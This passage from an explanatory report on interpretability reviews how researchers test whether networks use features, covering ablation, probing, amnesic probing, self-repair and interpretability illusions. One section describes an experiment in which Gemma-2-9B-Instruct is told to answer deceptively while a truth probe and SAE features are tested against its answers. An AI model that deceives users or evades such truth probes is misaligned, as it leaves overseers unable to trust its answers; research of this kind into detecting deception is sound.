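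$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)\right]$$

where "do" means that someone sets the predicate by hand and leaves everything else as it was. In practice, this is the average change in the output when the predicate goes from false to true.

In one experiment, a network classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical, where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change the answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. Comparing the network's answers for green and red bars would also have been misleading. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, the network would answer "vertical" for 90% of the green bars and 10%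 of the red ones.

The causal concept effect measures how the predicate affects the output, without examining the hidden feature. The same pairs can also test the feature if we record its activation. Kumar and colleagues define a feature as derived from a predicate if changing the predicate in the input changes the feature. Adding snow under an unchanged sky would not change the sky feature in the first table. Recording both the feature and the output on each pair shows whether the predicate affects each of them, but not whether it affects the output through the feature.

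Making the pairs is the hard part. Recolouring a bar is easy, but measuring how "male" affects a classifier for doctors would require replacing each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues use a generative model to produce two versions of a picture from the same random numbers but with different values of the predicate. Since the generator learns from the classifier's training data, it can pick up the same confounds. For example, it may also add a car when it adds a bicycle. With text, people can write the pairs themselves, but the test then covers only the variations they thought of.

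Some predicates can't change alone. For example, a bar can't become green without ceasing to be red. Effects can also cancel out in the average. If green raised the score for "vertical" by 0.3 on half of the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 on the rest, the causal concept effect would be zero, so the individual pairs are worth checking too.

Even two pictures that differ only in the predicate don't show which aspect of it the feature responds to. If we add snow to a picture of a hillside and leave the sky unchanged, the sky can't explain a change in the feature's activation, but a feature for white ground would respond to the snow too. To rule that out, we need pictures of white ground without snow, such as a salt flat.

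## Does the network use the feature when it classifies?

A feature can respond only to snow and still have no effect on the output, like the idle unit in the addition network. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers remove it (ablation), leave the rest of the network unchanged, and check whether the output changes.

### What ablation measures

The usual way to ablate a unit is to set its activation to zero on every input, without retraining the network. In the last layer, this subtracts the unit's contribution from every class score. For the photograph that scored 6.5 for "ski resort" and 5.0 for "igloo", the snow unit contributed 3.0 to the first score and 2.8 to the second. Ablating it leaves 3.5 and 2.2, so the lead shrinks only from 1.5 to 1.3. Ablating the mountain unit instead subtracts only 1.0 and 0.2, but it cuts the lead to 0.7.

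A unit in an earlier layer affects the output through the later layers, so researchers can't calculate its effect from a single weight and have to run the network again without it. They usually report the change in accuracy over many pictures, which is a coarser measure than the change in scores. Neither of the two ablations above would lower accuracy, because the classification is still "ski resort" after each one.

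### Twenty units for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues ablated each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the scene classifier they had labelled with network dissection. After each ablation, they measured how well the network could still distinguish pictures of each class from those of all other classes. They ranked the units by how much removing them reduced this ability on the training pictures, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new pictures.

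The four units that mattered most to "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the results of removing them and others:

| Units removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *(guessing)* | 50% | 0.27% |

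The middle column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on ski resorts and the accuracy on everything else. A classifier that never answers "ski resort" scores 50%, because it is wrong on every ski resort and right on everything else. The score near 50% without the 20 units therefore means that the network has almost stopped recognising ski resorts. With only those 20 units, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as before but can hardly recognise anything else.

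The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

The 20 units also help the network recognize classes other than ski resorts. Every class has the same number of test pictures, so failing on every ski resort could lower the overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so accuracy must have fallen on other classes too. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes tended to match their labels better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if a snow detector is useful for ski resorts, igloos and glaciers.

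This is strong evidence that the network uses these units, but weaker evidence that "snow" is the right name for what the first one represents. The labels of the top four units all relate to ski resorts, which is encouraging because the ranking did not take labels into account. But if the "snow" unit responds to white ground, removing it would lower the accuracy on ski resorts by exactly as much.

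### Are selective units more important?

An earlier ablation study had seemed to show that units with a clear meaning are nothing special. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on ski resorts and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active on only one class has a selectivity of 1.

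They then ablated the units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage from removing it, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. In a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so more selective units tended to matter less. In a large ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that rely on highly selective single units may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that the result might not hold for features such as "snow".

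Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in AlexNet, an older image network, which they had trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points, which is too little to notice. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also reduced it on other classes, including fountains and hot springs.

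Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is ablated. Selectivity does predict the unit's largest accuracy loss in any single class, and the IoU between the unit and its label predicts it less strongly. The largest of 365 class losses will look substantial for almost any unit, if only by chance, so this finding needs a baseline. They compared the units with random directions in the same layer and found that ablating a random direction caused a smaller loss in its worst-hit class.

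They also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed. A simple classifier, given only how well the unit matched each of 1,198 predicates, predicted the right class 39% of the time on networks that were not in its training data. This tests the labels better than measuring the drop in accuracy alone, because a wrong label would usually lead to predicting the wrong class.

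The reply explains the ImageNet result better than the CIFAR-10 result. With only ten classes, a loss of 50 points in one would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, so averaging can't hide much. Part of the negative correlation probably comes from depth. Morcos and colleagues found that early layers had less selective units and that ablations there did more damage, which would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within a layer. When they looked at each layer separately, they found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later ones.

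Selective units may also seem unimportant because they are redundant. If two units both detect beds, removing one of them may have little effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes some of the conflicting results to this redundancy and points out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to penalise selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this showed that networks don't have to learn selective units and that learning them is sometimes harmful. Selectivity may still help at the start, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it is important for learning in the early epochs.

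The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained has a bed unit, and it recognises fewer bedrooms when that unit is removed. Another AlexNet might have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, but that matters little for explaining how this one classifies.

### Probes can read what the task doesn't need

There is even less reason to assume that the network uses a probe's direction, because that direction comes from a separate training run, whereas the units in these experiments were part of the network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran the experiment that Belinkov's review describes, in which a linguistic property had the same value in every training example.

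The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. For one set of networks, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many pairs in mixed tenses. Finally, they trained probes to read tense from both, and did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the results for one of the four types of network:

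| Predicate | Probe accuracy, predicate varied in training | Probe accuracy, predicate held constant |
|---|---|---|
| tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Across all four types of network, the two figures were never more than 2.7 points apart.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network with random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%. This was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

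Networks can also pick up useless information without help from embeddings. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

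These experiments show that a network can encode a predicate it doesn't need, but the predicate might still influence its answers. A network trained only on the past tense might accidentally respond to the present tense, and only an intervention could reveal that.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, carried out such an intervention on BERT. To remove a property, such as a word's part of speech, they repeatedly erased probe directions, using the method that Kumar and colleagues later tested. They stopped when a new probe did hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Then they ran the rest of the network on the altered activations and measured how well it still did its own task of predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

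They applied this to BERT's last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
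| part of speech, basic | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows matter most here. A probe could tell 85% of the time whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information didn't hurt performance at all. Parts of speech were also easy for a probe to identify, but removing them hurt performance far more than removing random directions did.

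Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy has no correlation with its importance. The rank correlation was only about 0.09 in size, but with six properties it would have had to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how one measures the probe's success. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beat the most common answer, the correlation with the damage from removing them is 0.77. That figure isn't reliable either, because properties with many possible values tend to have both a low baseline and many directions to remove. Elazar and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the importance of properties when the number of removed directions differs so much. But we don't need a correlation to show that reading doesn't imply use, because phrase boundaries are readable but unused.

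Even that result holds only for the setting in the table. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase starts from the last layer lowered its accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points, and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points. Removing random directions instead lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. In the same setting, accuracy fell to 4.7% whether grammatical roles or an equal number of random directions were removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical roles there.

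The kind of error can be more informative than the number of errors. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about basic parts of speech from BERT, its accuracy on hidden determiners (words like "the") fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. A network that can no longer distinguish parts of speech would be expected to make such errors, like predicting "rotate" instead of "and", so they support both the claim that the feature represents part of speech and the claim that BERT uses it.

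Still, the method can remove more than the property, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on negation words. It can also remove too little, since later layers may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect.

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) avoids the first problem by changing the sentence instead of the activations. In a Spanish sentence about a male programmer, for example, it changes "el programador talentoso" to "la programadora talentosa" and leaves the rest alone. Probes that had read grammatical gender from whole sentences with over 90% accuracy were right only about 60% of the time once the data included such altered sentences. Comparing the pairs also showed that the language model RoBERTa was much more likely to suggest "beautiful" as the adjective for a feminine noun and "rational" for a masculine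 one. This shows that gender influences the model's answer, but not which feature it acts through.

Some probes do find features that the network uses. Belinkov describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a language model's activations so that a probe could better read whether the subject was singular or plural. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, although its performance on ordinary text hardly changed. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result only as a hypothesis about what the network uses, and following it up with an intervention or another kind of probing.

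### When ablating a probe's direction has no effect

Suppose someone removes the direction of a snow probe and the network classifies as well as before. This could mean that the network doesn't use snow, but there are two other possible explanations.

One is that the information is still there. Recall the layer in which unit 1 is $s + n$ and unit 2 is $n$, where $s$ is 1 for snow and $n$ is an unrelated fluctuation. The best probe is (1, −1). Removing this direction changes both units to

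$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + n$$

The old probe subtracts one unit from the other, so its output is now always zero, which suggests that the information about snow is gone. But each unit still rises by 0.5 when the picture contains snow, and later layers can use that. Removing the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0), would have worked here, because it leaves only $n$.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed ten directions that carry information about which language a text is in. At selected layers of three language models, a probe trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% accuracy, while a probe trained after it was still close to perfect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting any ablation. In that study, erasing the whole subspace from which linear probes could read the information showed that the models depended on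 it. In every pretrained model tested, the layer where a probe read best was different from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

The other possibility is that the probe found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with probes that predict a number. If the directions in a layer are uncorrelated with each other, the weight that the probe gives to each one is

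$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is the direction's variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a small variance makes the weight large. Suppose that there are 100 examples and the target has a variance of 1. One direction varies a lot ($\sigma^2 = 4$) and has a real covariance of 1 with the target. Another hardly varies at all ($\sigma^2 = 0.0001$) and has a covariance of 0.001, which is about what chance would produce. The weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the meaningless direction. With a penalty of $\lambda = 10$, they become 0.24 and 0.01.

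Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model in which earlier work had found a direction that affects the birth years it gives for people. They took the activations for one person, replaced the part along a probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer moved to that decade. They measured error as the mean squared distance, in decades, between the model's answer and that decade.

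| Direction | Error when reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate probe was useless for changing the answer, since the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. Some of its accuracy is an artefact, because its 4,096 weights were fitted to the same 8,000 examples used to test it. But a small artificial network gave the same result with data that covered every possible input up to a certain length, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. The comparison somewhat favours the second probe, because Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by how well the swaps worked. An ablation or other intervention along a probe's direction may therefore fail because of the probe.

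### Features that a truth probe reads, and features that change the answer

In one experiment, Tiwari and colleagues combined probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and ablation to test whether the SAE features that a truth probe relies on also drive a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it called each statement true or false. Their probe, a direction for truth, separated true from false statements almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.98).

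1. Rank the 16,384 SAE features by how closely their direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe's weights, $|w \cdot d_i|$.
2. Rank the same features by the model's sensitivity to them. This is the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature's activation.
3. Form three groups of equal size: features near the top of both rankings ("shared"), features near the top of the probe's ranking only ("probe-only"), and random ones.
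4. Subtract each group's contribution from the layer, and count how often the answer changes.

Only 12 of the top 100 features in each ranking appeared in both, and the proportion was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. By chance, the two top-100 lists would have shared fewer than one feature, so the probe contains some information about what the model uses.

Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes weren't due to a general breakdown. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only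 features changed 8.5%. This fairer comparison suggests that the probe-only features matter to the model, but less than the shared ones.

They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| top of the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
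| top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The 16 features in the first row came from a procedure that searched for those contributing most to the probe's output, considering both how active each feature is and how well it aligns with the probe. The procedure used no information about the model's answers, yet its features changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction did (18.1%). They also changed the probe's output the most. So the probe was a good guide to what the model uses when features were chosen by their contribution to its output. Even a feature that aligns perfectly with the probe contributes almost nothing if it is hardly ever active.

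The paper takes the direction of the changes as further evidence that the shared features carry information about truth. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so far more answers could change in that direction. About 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers, which is a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4. Features that only push the model towards answering "True" would also produce this difference.

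These results all come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. The autoencoder also reproduces the layer only approximately, so its features may not capture everything the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues caution that features which change the answers in this setting are not necessarily part of a general mechanism for deception.

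## Can interventions on features mislead as well?

Intervening on a feature gives better evidence that the network uses it than a correlation does, but it can still mislead. Removing a feature the network normally uses may leave the output unchanged, and changing one it normally doesn't use may alter the output.

### Two routes to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network with a backup route. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

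$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

Suppose we ablate A by setting it to 0. If $X$ is 1, B is still 1, so the output is still 1. If $X$ is 0, A was already 0. Ablating A therefore never changes the output, and neither does ablating B. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both makes the output always 0.

We also can't choose between the two explanations by testing which units are sufficient, because the network works perfectly with A alone and with B alone. We can't pick the simpler one either, because they are equally simple.

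Setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 does help. The output changes to 1, which could not happen if the network relied only on B. The same test works for B. In practice, this means copying A's value from a run with $X = 1$, as Geiger and his co-authors did with the addition network.

Ablation fails here because "A or B" equals B when A is 0. If the output were "A and B", setting A to 0 when $X$ is 1 would change the output, but setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 would not. Anyone who doesn't know how a network combines its units should try both interventions.

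Removing units in pairs would also reveal the backup route, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and a feature may have more than one backup. Which routes are redundant can also depend on the input. Finding the right interventions in a large network is still an open problem.

### Self-repair in language models

Unit B does the same thing whether or not A is there. In language models, later layers can change what they do when an earlier one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer mattered to the score of the model's top answer in two ways:

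- The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score, with all other layers held as they were.
- The *total effect* is how far the score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and the later layers are free to respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer (a layer that brings in information from earlier words), a later attention layer added more to the score than before. Some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. A layer that directly contributed 10 points would therefore seem to contribute only about 3.

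It is unclear why a model would learn such backups. Dropout would be an obvious reason, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so it remains open whether single features also have backups.

Some of the compensation may come from how layers interact in ordinary runs, rather than from a response to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output, even in ordinary runs. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. The reversal grew or shrank when they changed the strength of the previous layer's output. Suppose that one layer adds 10 to a score and the next subtracts 3 in response. Ablating the first layer then lowers the score by only 7,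 because the next layer no longer subtracts 3.

This probably isn't the whole explanation for self-repair. The reversals are strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while the layers that lower the top answer's score come late. GPT-2 also doesn't show the reversals, even though earlier researchers found backup components in it.

The best remedy is to report both the direct and the total effect. Holding the later layers at their original values prevents them from compensating, but it also hides any influence the feature has through them. If a feature has a large direct effect and a small total effect, the network uses it but can compensate for its loss.

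### Removing too little or too much

As the experiments on erasing probe directions showed, an ablation can leave some of the information about a property in place, or remove other information along with it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both errors. An intervention's *completeness* is how fully it changes the intended property, and its *selectivity* is how well it leaves other properties alone. (This is not the selectivity of probes or of single units.)

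They tested the language model BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". The interventions were meant to change how the model represented the subject's number (singular or plural) without affecting how it represented the other noun's number. To check each intervention, they trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent.

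If $p$ is the probability that such a probe gives to "plural" after the intervention, then

$$\text{completeness of setting the subject to plural} = p$$

$$\text{completeness of removing its number} = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

A complete removal should thus leave the probe at 50%. Selectivity is 1 if the probe for the other noun gives the same probabilities as before. Canby and colleagues combined the two scores into "reliability", their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

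| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes the property) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (sets the opposite value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| three gradient methods (set the opposite value) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

INLP, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, repeatedly erases probe directions. AlterRep uses the same probes, but moves the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. The gradient methods adjust the activations until a non-linear probe gives the opposite answer. Each method's strength can be adjusted, and the table shows results at the strength with the highest reliability. Stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. No method was reliable in all layers. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers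 10 to 12.

Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because its target is a state that no sentence produces. A subject can be plural instead of singular, but it can't lack grammatical number altogether. The probes weren't trained on such activations, so their outputs are hard to interpret. The formula may also score removal too low. If the probe gave "plural" a probability of 90% for every sentence, it could no longer tell singular from plural, yet the completeness would be only 0.2.

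BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but after AlterRep set the opposite value, it chose the wrong form almost every time. This is stronger evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than a drop to 50% would have been, because general damage would leave BERT guessing, while a network that uses the subject's number should choose the opposite form. However, the selectivity score covers only one other property, so it would miss damage to anything else.

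### Switching on an unused route

An intervention can also change the output exactly as predicted by creating a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that simply returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

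Unit $h_1$ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit $h_2$ is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. To copy a direction's value from a run with activations $h'$ into a run with activations $h$, we compute

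$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Here are the results of copying from a run with $x = 5$ into one with $x = 1$:

| What we copy | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying $v$ works as well as copying $h_3$. The difference between the runs along $v$ comes from $h_1$, but because $v$ combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, copying it also changes $h_2$, which, unlike $h_1$, affects the output. Copying both units in full has no effect on the output, since $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. Ablation has the same problem. Removing $v$ from the run with $x = 1$ leaves hidden values of (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, which wrongly suggests that the network relied on $v$.

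Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model can complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gave something to. It answers "Mary". Earlier work had shown that it uses the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes this order in one of the layers that process each word separately. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Copying the best direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Copying only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output reduced it by 13.5%. Copying the whole layer increased the preference by 8%. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random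 numbers.

### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to both the term and the evidence. Some of them had developed the search method used to find the direction.

Critics objected that the search in GPT-2 Small had failed. Copying the direction changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they had seen about 85% in a study of another model. A 46.7% reduction in preference can also be a small change in probability. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this point, and argue that halving the preference is a lot for a single component because several usually work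 together.

Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall, because it fitted and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction found that way could encode little more than "give the other answer". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Their main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the toy network, $h_3$ is clearly the right one. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this vector from the run with $x = 5$ changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify $h_3$ as an illusion.

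However, this result depends on leaving the vector at its length of 0.45. If we scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, copying along it gives 5, the full effect. The test then wrongly accepts the illusory direction $v$ as well, because the part of $v$ that can affect the output points the same way. The toy network is a poor example for judging this test because it has only one output. Copying all the units involved, as in the last row of the table, does distinguish $v$ from $h_3$.

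Wu and colleagues also disagree with Makelov and colleagues more fundamentally, concluding that these effects are just facts about how the network represents things. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that with rotated axes, the toy network's illusory direction can take the place of the faithful one, but they reply that in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 Small. Both found that intervening on a direction in the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, changes the answer far more often than intervening on the direction inside the layer (70% against 4% in Wu and colleagues' version). Makelov and colleagues' concern seems justified when the goal is to explain an ordinary answer. If copying a whole layer doesn't change the answer, that layer probably doesn't normally carry the information, unless two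 effects inside it cancel out.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Besides copying a direction, which is simple, researchers can train a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They replace one of these variables with its value from another run, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. They train the map to maximize interchange accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that a hypothesis predicts.

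Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, this test is almost meaningless. A suitable map exists for any network and any hypothesis, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
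- the network is large enough to fit the hypothesis's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second condition fails for the addition network, for example, which has the same hidden activations for (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4). But Sutter and colleagues show that it almost certainly holds for standard language models with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. The map can therefore, in effect, do the task itself by computing what the hypothesis predicts and returning any activations that make the network give that answer.

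This also happens in practice. Using the same kind of task with two names, Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the model first determines the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a small random network with a different task, it was over 80%. These networks don't even meet the proof's last condition.

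The usual solution is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. With linear maps, interchange accuracy on the names task rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This makes the results look more meaningful, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that impression. If a network stores snow in a curved arrangement, a linear map may miss it, and the failure wouldn't show whether the network uses snow. In Canby and colleagues' experiments, non-linear methods were more reliable in BERT's early and middle layers, so the assumption may matter most there. Linearity doesn't prevent every false success either, since copying the illusory direction in GPT-2 Small is a linear intervention.

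A better safeguard is to test the map on cases that differ from its training data. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. An ordinary split into training and test sentences would have missed this failure. Another safeguard is to train the same kind of map on a random network as a null model.

### What several tests can show together

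The small networks in this report show why one kind of intervention isn't enough. The table below lists whether each test can change the output:

| Feature | Remove it | Copy it from another run | Copy every unit it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit A in the addition network | no | no | no |
| unit A in "A or B" | no | yes | yes |
| direction $v$ through $h_1$ and $h_2$ | yes | yes | no |
| unit $h_3$ | yes | yes | yes |

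The three columns together distinguish all four features, though no single column does. They identify an idle unit, a unit with a backup, a direction that works through a dormant route, and a unit that the network relies on. In a large network the results are a matter of degree, and the tests also need probes to check what else the intervention changed and new data to check that the feature wasn't fitted to the examples.

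Makelov and colleagues' work on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small comes close to such a combination. With new names and sentence templates, copying the direction they found there changed the answer in 74.8% of cases. It reduced the model's preference for the right name by 140.7%, so that on average the model preferred the wrong name. The reduction was similar when they copied the whole residual stream at that point (123.6%) or only the part of the direction that the relevant later components can read (127.5%). The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one those components are most sensitive to, compared with less than 0.04 for typical random directions. The earlier components known to detect the order of the names also write to the direction they found.

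A dormant route could have caused the change in the answers, and the similarity of 0.78 shows only that later components could read the direction. But together, the results trace the information from the components that write it to those that read it, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues could make these checks because earlier researchers had already identified the components GPT-2 Small uses for this task.

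## What have these explanations been good for in practice?

Someone who knows what a feature responds to and how the network uses it should be better at predicting the network's answers, correcting its faults, and deciding when to overrule it. Researchers have tested all three, with mixed results.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Mu and Andreas used their logical labels to design pictures that would fool a scene classifier. The labelled units are in the last hidden layer, so each has a single weight for each class. They looked for units that strongly support a class but whose label includes a concept that doesn't belong with it. For example, one unit that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. If the label is right, pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor should make the classifier more likely to answer "clean room".

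They tried four such edits on the network they had labelled, ResNet-18, and on three other networks trained on the same scenes:

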